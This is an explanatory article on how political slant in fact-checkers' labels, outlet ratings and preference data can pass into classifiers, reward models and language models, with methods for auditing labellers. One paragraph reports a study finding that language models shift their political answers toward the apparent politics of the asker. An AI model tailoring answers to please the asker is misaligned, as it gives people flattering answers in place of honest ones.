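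Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, had more success than NewsGuard in challenging a similar demand. In a separate ruling in August 2025, the same court called its case "a straightforward First Amendment violation" and blocked the investigation. The Commission withdrew its demands to both organizations on the same day, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The Media Matters decision concerned retaliation for the group's reporting on adverts beside extremist posts, so it provides little evidence about whether outlet ratings are fair.

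None of these rulings has tested NewsGuard's ratings. The company argues that the Commission's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased, so its argument does not require a court to test them. An earlier case did not test them either. Consortium News, a left-leaning website with low ratings, sued NewsGuard in 2023, and a federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025 on the ground that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the company, likewise describes its whole business as expressing opinions about the reliability of news sources. Treating the ratings as opinion gives NewsGuard a strong legal defence, but it is also a reason for developers to be wary of storing them as labels of fact.

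On appeal, NewsGuard argued that the investigation had restricted its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked the company's lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused. The court had not ruled by early December, and the conditions on the four advertising groups remained in force.

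## What models learn from fact-checkers' labels

In a large enough collection of labels, the labellers' careless mistakes cancel out. But if labellers make more mistakes about one party than about the other, a model will learn the difference as if it were a fact about the claims, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

### Errors that more data won't remove

Suppose that a claim has a chance p of being false. Fact-checkers mark a share w of true claims as false and a share m of false claims as true. Given plenty of labels, a classifier's estimate will settle at:

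Learned chance of falsehood = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

If w and m are both 10% for everyone, a claim with a 40% chance of being false scores 42%. These errors pull scores towards 50% but never past it, so a cutoff of 50% still sorts claims correctly.

Now suppose that fact-checkers wrongly mark 30% of Party A's true claims as false, but only 10% of Party B's. A claim with a 40% chance of being false will score 54% if it comes from Party A and 42% if it comes from Party B. A platform that demotes everything above 50% will demote only Party A's claim.

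A model can still learn the bias when the speaker's name is hidden, because wording can reveal the party. If Party A makes 80% of the checked claims that contain a certain phrase, fact-checkers will mark an average of 26% of the true claims with that phrase as false. The model will then score the same claim at about 52%, whoever makes it. The bias against Party A therefore also affects Party B's politicians and anyone else who uses the phrase.

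A classifier can learn to treat a topic as a sign of falsehood even when every fact-checker's verdict is correct. If fact-checkers rate many false claims about vaccines and few true ones, the classifier can mark down a clinic's accurate notice because it contains the word "vaccine". When articles are labelled by their outlet's rating, a classifier can also predict the labels well by recognising a publisher's style, without learning anything about accuracy.

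### Detectors trained on outlet ratings

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, tested for several of these shortcuts. They collected 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, published between 2017 and 2022, and gave each article its publisher's label from Media Bias/Fact Check. They counted questionable, conspiracy, pseudoscience and satire sites as unreliable, and all others as reliable. They then masked publishers' references to themselves and trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model.

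The detector learned patterns of reliability on one side of politics that transferred poorly to the other. The researchers measured performance with a coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The detector scored 0.46 on new articles from a random split of the collection. When the researchers left left-leaning publishers out of the training data, it scored 0.49 on familiar kinds of publisher but 0.30 on the left-leaning ones. When they excluded right-leaning publishers instead, the scores were 0.56 and 0.19.

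The detector also made more mistakes on partisan publishers when its training data included both sides. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often the detector matched the publisher's label.

| Publisher's label | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable source | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32% | 79% | 31% |

The detector wrongly flagged about 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning publishers, compared with 14% on the left and 7% in the centre. It also missed more articles from questionable publishers on the right, so it was worse at telling reliable right-leaning publishers from questionable ones, rather than uniformly harsh on the right. A reliable conservative newspaper would still have reason to complain, since the detector would wrongly flag its articles about three times as often as a reliable centrist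 paper's.

Some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct judgements of the articles. Each article takes its site's label, so rating a sound article from a questionable site as credible counts as an error. When the researchers read 157 articles from across the categories, they considered only 30 (19%) likely or almost certain to deserve the label "non-credible".

Publisher style was a serious problem when the training data came from few publishers. With the full range of publishers, the detector scored about 0.1 lower on unfamiliar publishers than on familiar ones. When the researchers trained it on only the most prolific publisher in each category, the gap grew to 0.5, even though the training data still included hundreds of thousands of articles. Developers are therefore likely to gain much more from adding publishers than from adding articles from the same few.

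### From preferences to rewards

Reward models usually turn the gap between two scores into a chance of preference with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It can rank anything that people compare in pairs, and *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) uses it to place political arguments on a scale. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

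Chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Turning the formula round gives the gap that the reward model will learn:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(chance of preferring A / chance of preferring B)

Suppose raters compare left-leaning and right-leaning statements of equal quality and prefer the left-leaning one 60% of the time. The learned gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. To earn the same reward, a right-leaning statement would need to be good enough that raters would choose it 60% of the time on quality alone.

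This can happen without any rater being extreme. If 70% of the raters lean left, 30% lean right and everyone picks their own side's statement 75% of the time, the left-leaning statement wins 60% of the comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap could easily fall between 0 and 0.8, so a developer might not notice it. With 10,000, it will almost certainly fall between 0.36 and 0.45, because more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the effect of the raters' lean.

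The next stage of training can enlarge the lean. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the language model that this training aims to produce:

New chance of an answer = old chance × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the chances add up to 100%, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. If two equally good answers were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.41 has the following effect.

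| β | Chance of the left-leaning answer, out of the two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Real training only approximates this formula, and developers choose β to suit the scale of their rewards. Even so, if raters lean moderately to one side and choose the other side's statement 40% of the time, training on their choices can produce a model that almost never chooses it.

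### Reward models trained on truth

A reward model can lean left even when a developer trains it on true and false statements to avoid raters' politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

The researchers first tested three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data. For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, in a similar style. For example, one pair contains a call for police reform and a call to give the police more power. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

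They then trained their own reward models on four collections of true and false statements:

- FEVER, which covers facts about people and things taken from Wikipedia.
- SciQ, which covers science.
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt language models into giving false answers.
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on each collection, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They repeated the training five times for each combination of collection and model size, using different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements earned higher average rewards, and larger models usually leaned further left.

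If each combination were a fair coin toss, at least 11 of the 12 would come out left only about 0.3% of the time. But the 12 were not independent. They shared a family of models and a set of test statements, and a flaw in either could have skewed all 12 results.

The experiment shows that a truthfulness score can acquire a political lean even when its labels have almost no political content. An auditor who found a lean in a score trained on fact-checks would therefore not have proved that the fact-checkers put it there. The experiment also doesn't show that fact-checkers lean left, because none of the four collections consists of their verdicts.

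#### Two explanations that failed

Fulay and colleagues suspected that the training data contained some political content. They searched it with political keywords, read the matches and checked samples with GPT-3.5. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political. They removed the political content they found before training the models, but the political lean still appeared.

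They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to give statements containing them lower scores and penalise the right by accident. They trained a simple program that counted sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result for that collection. For the other three, its results were not clearly related to those of the reward models. This rules out simple word patterns as the main cause there, but a language model can pick up subtler features of style.

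#### Where the lean reversed

The lean varied by topic. The researchers used a regression to estimate a general effect of political lean and an adjustment for each topic. Each figure below is the sum of the two. A negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Models trained on true and false statements | Models trained on preferences |
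|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The results by topic give little support to one possible explanation, that the models learned to lean left because the left is correct more often. Scientific evidence most clearly supports one side on climate change, yet the models trained on true and false statements leaned further left on labour unions, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Many of the test statements are also about what governments should do. Facts alone cannot make such statements true or false, so a truthfulness score that is higher for one side's values is measuring something besides truth.

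GPT-3.5 wrote the test statements, and it may have expressed one side's views more naturally than the other's. When the researchers asked another language model to classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% chance of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% chance of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements sounded left-leaning, such as one that defended school choice in terms of parents' values and preferences. The reward models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not use them to train a language model, so nobody knows how much their political lean would have affected its answers.

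### The model underneath

Later work suggests a cause that Fulay and colleagues did not test. Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and the associations it learned from that text may remain after the training on labels.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores each model gave to possible answers. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships. In one case, where a developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

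The researchers found the same difference in the original language models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. This is good evidence that correcting the labels won't necessarily correct the scores. It isn't evidence of a left or right lean, because love and freedom aren't specific to either side.

Fulay's team trained all its reward models from Pythia, so a political lean inherited from Pythia would explain why four such different collections gave similar results. The main reason to doubt this is that earlier work, cited by the team, shows that language models tend to lean further right before this kind of training than after it. Repeating the experiment with several starting models would help settle whether the lean is inherited.

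Other studies have since found that language models' own answers lean left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with German parties' positions using the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voting-advice quiz. The models' answers matched those of left-leaning parties more closely, and the lean was strongest in larger models, which fits the effect of size in the 2024 experiment.

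It is harder to say how far the models lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the large number of papers reporting a left lean as convincing evidence that it exists, but many papers can share the same faulty test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that the popular Political Compass quiz exaggerated the lean of some of them, including GPT-3.5. Its measures of political lean often shifted with the wording of the prompt, although models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left.

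A model's measured political lean also depends on the apparent politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three different tests when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking. When the asker seemed to be a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved most. Some of the lean these tests measure may therefore come from tailoring answers to what the asker seems likely to want to hear. This is a less likely explanation for the lean of reward models trained on true and false statements, because they weren't trained on anyone's approval.

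### Language models as outlet raters

Developers can also skip the labels and ask a language model how reliable a website is. This is much cheaper than hiring analysts, and a chatbot that searches the web has to make a similar judgement whenever it chooses between sources.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites. They asked the models to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 for unfamiliar sites. They then compared the answers with the combined human ratings that Lin and colleagues had published.

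On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the ratings from three competing companies' models had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other, but 0.50 with the human experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agreed more with each other because they learned from much of the same text. Averaging several models' answers would do little to remove an error that they share.

The researchers looked for political bias by subtracting the human rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 sites with a mostly Democratic or mostly Republican audience. Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, rated sites on the left significantly more generously. When the researchers told the models to answer as Republicans, all nine favoured the right instead. Telling them to answer as political independents removed any significant bias in five models and brought all nine models'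 ratings closer to the experts'.

However, subtracting the experts' ratings from a model's can make the model look biased when it isn't. Suppose that experts give left-leaning sites an average of 0.7 and right-leaning ones 0.5. A model that ranks the sites in the same order as the experts, but spreads its ratings twice as widely around 0.6, will give averages of 0.8 and 0.4. It will seem to rate the left 0.1 too high and the right 0.1 too low. Left-leaning sites did have higher human ratings in this data, so part of the measured bias could have come from how widely the models spread their ratings.

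Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Decoding AI Judgment* by comparing sites that NewsGuard had placed in the same category. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models rated 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's unreliable outlets as unreliable. They matched NewsGuard's ratings less often for reliable outlets, 35% of which Llama 4 Maverick rated as unreliable.

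Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than left-leaning or centrist ones. Their explanations for unreliable ratings included the words "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The models could therefore misclassify a reliable site because it covers a lot of politics. The comparison is imperfect because NewsGuard's reliable category includes both excellent sites and ones that barely qualify. If more of the right-leaning sites barely qualified, even an unbiased model would make more mistakes about them.

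#### Whose opinion the models share

Both studies treated the human ratings as the standard. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) also compared models with ordinary people from different political camps. They asked three models, in English and German, about 27 American and 20 German outlets. Their expert ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, where one editor has the final say. The table shows the correlations for the credibility of the American outlets.

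| Ratings | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but so were the experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues reasonably suggest that the models' apparent lean could come from agreeing with the experts rather than from a political stance. In that case, the models' disagreement with Republicans is justified if the experts at Media Bias/Fact Check are right about these outlets, but if they are too hard on conservative outlets, the models are too.

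In the German results, all three models again agreed closely with the experts on credibility, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. Llama's ratings were closer to those of Germans on the liberal right (0.57) than to those on the liberal left (0.45), so these results don't show a uniform left lean either.

### Judgement or memory

When a language model's ratings of outlets match NewsGuard's or Media Bias/Fact Check's, the model may have assessed the outlets well, or it may be repeating what people wrote about them in its training data. The difference matters to a developer who wants to use a model as an independent check on human raters.

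Loru and colleagues tested this by giving models only a site's address. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 without the homepage and 0.86 with it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. An address contains almost no information about a site's accuracy, so most of the models' performance must have come from what they already associated with the site's name. The researchers later published the work as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*.

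Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, had found something similar for political lean. GPT-4 placed sites on a scale from far left to far right using only their addresses, and its ratings correlated at 0.89 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. But it gave no rating for about two-thirds of the 5,877 sites, especially the less popular ones, as one would expect if it was relying on memory.

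Five of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. They therefore rated the reputation of a different organisation with the same initials.

In the study of American and German outlets, 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, one of the surveys in the comparison, as did 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. A model can use a rating without naming its source, so these figures are a minimum for how often the models used these ratings.

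In the table of American outlets, Mixtral's ratings correlate at 0.84 with the experts' but only 0.08 with the independents', although the experts' and independents' ratings correlate at 0.77 with each other. If Mixtral had used one ranking throughout, its correlation with the independents would have to be at least 0.30. The researchers adapted their prompts to each source's scale, which measured factual reporting for Media Bias/Fact Check and trustworthiness for the public survey. The models therefore probably ranked the same outlets differently depending on how the question was worded. That is easier to explain if Media Bias/Fact Check's terms led the models to recall its ratings than if the models made a considered judgement of each outlet.

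Giving a model an article instead of a web address doesn't remove the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues also tried two models that write out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's model scored 0.52, and the trained detector scored 0.41 on the same articles. But the reasoning often referred to publishers and quoted people whose reliability the model had already learned, so the researchers think the scores overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar material.

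A model's memory of a site's reputation is some evidence, and a human reader would use reputation too. But that memory can't independently confirm the ratings it came from, and it fails on new sites, where help is most needed. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system rates a site from its articles without using its name, so it gives a better idea of how well a model can judge the articles themselves. Developers could test any model more directly by showing it the same article under two publishers' names. If the score changes a lot, it depends heavily on the publisher's name.

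### Tests that reward agreement with PolitiFact

Models are much worse at recalling verdicts on individual claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or say they lacked enough information. The main comparison scored the models on 6,137 claims using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally.

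Without outside help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed for longer reasoning scored only slightly higher. Searching the web raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a source.

The models improved most when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and the best reached 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the researchers supplied the three most relevant summaries, the one about the claim being checked was among them 96% of the time. A model could therefore get the right answer by finding that summary and copying the verdict.

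Web search offered a similar shortcut. When GPT models rated claims using search, between 44% and 59% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim. This is useful for someone who wants to know what PolitiFact found, but it doesn't test whether a model can weigh evidence.

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues supports the conclusion that language models can reach PolitiFact's label when given PolitiFact's article. This is narrower than the researchers' own conclusion that models can reach the right label when they have good information. Giving the models the evidence without the verdict would show how well they can determine the label themselves.

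Bias in fact-checkers' verdicts affects any benchmark that uses them as its answer key. Suppose a fact-checker judges 100 claims and gets ten wrong, eight of them by marking true Republican claims false. A model that judges every claim correctly will score 90%, while one that copies the fact-checker's verdicts will score 100%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the slanted one.

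Disagreement between fact-checkers also makes high scores harder to interpret. Snopes matched PolitiFact's rating only 70% of the time, so a model that fact-checked as well as Snopes might match PolitiFact no more often. A model that scores above 70% may just be better at predicting PolitiFact's habits, such as how much context must be missing before it lowers a rating from Mostly True to Half True.

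## How to audit the people who label moderation and preference data

Testing a model against fact-checkers' verdicts rewards it for repeating their mistakes, so an audit has to test the labellers themselves. Auditors can change the speaker's name on a claim, hide its source, compare raters statistically, look for agreement across political lines, or retrain a model on different people's labels. Each method detects only some kinds of slant.

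### Swapping the speaker's party

The most direct test of verdict bias is an experiment:

1. Collect claims that a politician from either party could plausibly have made, such as one about last year's inflation rate.
2. Write two versions of each claim that differ only in the speaker's name and party.
3. Show each rater one version, chosen at random, and never both.
4. Compare how often raters flag each version as false or misleading.

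Suppose that each version gets 400 ratings, and that raters flag Party A's version 60% of the time and Party B's 50% of the time. The standard error of the ten-point gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the bias could be small or very large. An auditor would need far more ratings, about 4,400 of each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as three points.

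This calculation treats every rating as independent, but ratings by the same person tend to be alike. A standard correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 40 people supplied each version's ratings, ten apiece, and ρ were 0.1, the standard error would rise to 4.8 points and the interval would barely exclude zero.

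Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. If Democratic raters flagged the Republican version 20 percentage points more often and Republican raters did the reverse, the overall gap could be zero. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap separately for each group of raters.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), a study of language models used to label political text, describes an earlier swap experiment of this kind, in which human coders classified Austrian political statements as positive, neutral or negative. They were 22 percentage points more likely to choose "positive" when they saw the Green Party's name than when they saw no party. The coders were judging what a statement meant, not whether it was true, but a party label clearly can change how people read the same words.

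Raters can show a gap without disliking a party. If Party A's politicians make more false claims, a rater who can't check a claim might reasonably be more suspicious when one of them makes it. A professional fact-checker has less excuse, because the verdict is supposed to rest on evidence about the claim.

The swap also works only for claims that both parties might make. Few raters would believe that a leading Republican had called for a national ban on handguns, and the most divisive claims are often the hardest to swap. The experiment cannot detect bias in which claims labellers choose to check, or bias against a party's usual topics or vocabulary, since both versions have the same words.

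### Hiding the source

An auditor can avoid inventing speakers by asking new raters to judge real, already labelled claims. The auditor draws a random sample of each party's claims, removes names, logos and web addresses, and gives the claims to a panel with equal numbers from each political side. A second panel judges the same claims with the sources left in. Any difference between the two panels' ratings is the effect of knowing the source.

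The hidden-source panel can also check the original labels, but it has to examine the "true" labels as well as the "false" ones. The table shows two possible results.

| Labels the panel overturns | Party A | Party B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: "false" labels | 30% | 15% | Labellers were harsher on Party A |
| Case 1: "true" labels | 5% | 15% | |
| Case 2: "false" labels | 30% | 15% | Party A's claims were harder to judge |
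| Case 2: "true" labels | 30% | 15% | |

An auditor who looked only at "false" labels would get the same figures in both cases, and might wrongly accuse the labellers in the second case of bias.

The effects of raters' politics can also be confused with those of their age, sex or education. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies how different people judge the same images, separates these effects by comparing people who share a demographic trait but differ in politics, such as liberal women and conservative women. The same comparison would work for people who judge claims.

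Hiding the source from raters removes useful evidence as well as prejudice. Raters may judge a statistic less accurately if they don't know whether it came from a national statistics office or an anonymous blog. They may still recognise a famous quotation or guess a speaker's party from the wording, so auditors should ask them afterwards who they thought was speaking.

### Separating hard claims from harsh raters

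When several people have rated each item, an auditor can look for bias in existing labels without running an experiment. The simplest useful model has three parts:

Log-odds of a flag = d + s + m × match

Here d is the item's tendency to attract flags, usually called its difficulty, and s is the rater's severity. Match is 1 if the rater and the speaker are on the same political side and 0 if they aren't, so m measures how much a shared side changes the rating. Exam boards use similar models to adjust for strict markers.

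If d is 0 and s is 0.5, the rater has a 62% chance of flagging an opponent's claim. If m is −0.8, the chance falls to 43% when the speaker is on the rater's own side. Estimating m separately for Democratic and Republican raters would show whether one group favours its own side more.

Like a comparison of fact-checkers, the model can show that two groups treat the same claim differently, but not which group is right. If every rater is too harsh on Republicans by the same amount, that bias becomes part of d, and Republican claims appear to deserve more flags. If all the raters belong to one party, the model can't estimate m, because every rater has the same match for any given claim.

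#### When most raters share a slant

Dawid–Skene estimation, which two statisticians published in 1979 for cases where doctors disagree about the same patient, tries to work out who is right without an answer key. It gives each rater two error rates: how often they call a true claim false, and how often they call a false claim true. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each claim.
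2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Weighting raters by how often they agree with one another works well if they make their mistakes independently. A careless rater will often disagree with everyone else and so have less influence. The method fails when most raters make the same mistakes.

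For example, suppose five raters judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Two raters are always right. The other three share a slant and mark the same 30 true claims false, but are otherwise correct. The method starts with the majority's answers, which label 130 claims false. Measured against those answers, the three slanted raters make no errors, while the two accurate raters appear to miss 30 of the 130 false claims, an error rate of 23%. The method then gives the slanted raters more weight and never corrects the 30 wrong labels.

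The usual remedy is to include calibration claims whose answers come from a record both sides accept, such as an official vote count. However, raters who are fair about vote counts may still be unfair about what caused a recession, so the calibration claims need to cover the disputed subjects as far as possible.

### The formula behind Community Notes

X's Community Notes takes another approach, which is to look for judgements that survive political disagreement. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm under the feature's earlier name. It predicts how a user u will rate a note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

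Predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful.
- i(u) is the user's leniency.
- i(n) is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints.

The algorithm takes no input about anyone's politics. It places users closer together the more similarly they rate the same notes. The last term raises the predicted rating if the user and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

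The technique is called matrix factorisation because it breaks a huge, mostly empty table of users and notes into a few numbers for each. The algorithm chooses those numbers to minimise:

Sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squares of μ, i(u) and i(n)) + 0.03 × (squares of f(u) and f(n))

The last two terms penalize large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so the algorithm explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before it uses helpfulness. A note gets a high i(n) only if people with different viewpoints rate it well.

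In the example below, μ is 0.3, all users are equally lenient, and users on the left and right have viewpoints of −0.8 and 0.8. Note P has a viewpoint of −0.5 and note Q has a viewpoint of 0.

| | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users | Average if 90% of users lean left | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Note Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

A simple average would put note P first. The original algorithm displayed notes with an i(n) of at least 0.40, so it would show only note Q, even though nine out of ten users leaned left.

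Before computing the final scores, the algorithm ran once to give each note a provisional label, then dropped users whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This step and a filter on people who had written poor notes together removed about half of the raters.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the results on Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful than the average for other methods of choosing notes, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the notes reduced belief in misleading tweets about equally in both parties, but nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. That survey included notes that scored too low for public display, which may have widened the gap. Even so, an auditor shouldn't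 assume that a note with a high score appeals equally to both sides.

Auditors can apply the same formula to other labels if enough people have rated the same items. A large f(n) means an item's rating depends on who judges it, and f(u) roughly measures a rater's viewpoint when nobody has asked about their politics.

### What the formula can miss

Agreement between opposed raters is less informative when their opinions span a narrow range. If every contributor were a Democrat, the algorithm would find whatever divided Democrats and reward notes that bridged that division. The algorithm also can't correct a mistake that both sides make. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, adds that bridging algorithms do not address bias from omission. If no contributor writes a note on a false post, raters have no note to evaluate.

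Another omission is that X does not display notes that defend a post as accurate. Wack and Warren report that in March 2022 the company stopped giving such notes any status, because raters often marked them unhelpful on the basis that the post needed no note. Later that year it resumed giving them statuses, but not "Helpful".

#### More than one kind of disagreement

Another limitation is that the model places everyone on one line. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second line using the original small dataset, predictions improved very little. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line clearly mattered. In a test on a slightly later release of the data, it cut the typical error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third line added almost nothing.

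The first axis resembled the left-right political divide. The researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine were furthest along it, but nobody asked the raters whom they trusted.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters on the first line. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A liberal and a conservative who both trust health agencies could agree on a note that goes unpublished because people on both sides who distrust those agencies reject it. Adding the second line would not by itself get such notes published, because their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model. X would have to decide whether agreement across one division is enough to publish a note.

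#### Raters who learn to agree

The formula assumes that people rate notes honestly, but X gives them a reason not to. In September 2022, it began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side of the line then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and the match in viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

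It is hard to attribute all of this to the new rule, because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, when the researchers' "after" period begins. But they found a larger shift among established users than among new ones, which suggests that the arrival of new users was not the whole explanation.

Conformity would also make an audit understate bias. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that contributors and notes became less ideologically divided after X introduced the bridging algorithm in March 2022. People may have written fairer notes, or they may have learned which ratings the system would reward, and the ratings alone can't show which happened.

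Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. This protects consistent dissenters, but it can also give more weight to people with a consistent prejudice. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the existing Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality once it has accounted for ideology. Their version estimates each rater's quality but still places viewpoints on a single scale.

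### Retraining on different people's labels

None of these methods shows whether a slant among labellers reaches the scores that a model gives. To find out, an auditor can train the same model twice:

1. Find items that both Democratic and Republican raters have labelled.
2. Train one copy of the model on the Democrats' labels and another on the Republicans', with the same starting model and settings.
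3. Have both copies score a fixed set of left-leaning and right-leaning statements.
4. Repeat the exercise with raters divided at random, to see how large a difference chance produces.

The table gives a made-up result for a reward model. A negative number means that right-leaning statements scored lower on average.

| Labels used for training | Gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements |
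|---|---|
| Democratic raters | −0.30 |
| Republican raters | −0.10 |
| Random halves of all raters | −0.22 and −0.18 |

Dividing the raters by politics changes the gap between scores for left- and right-leaning statements by 0.20, five times as much as dividing them at random, so their politics affect the scores. But even the model trained on Republicans' ratings scores right-leaning statements lower. The remaining gap could come from a view that both groups share, from the test statements themselves, or from the starting model, as Christian and colleagues' work on reward models suggests.

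The comparison is fair only if both groups labelled the same items. If Republicans had mostly rated questions about taxes and Democrats mostly questions about climate, the two models would differ even if nobody was biased.

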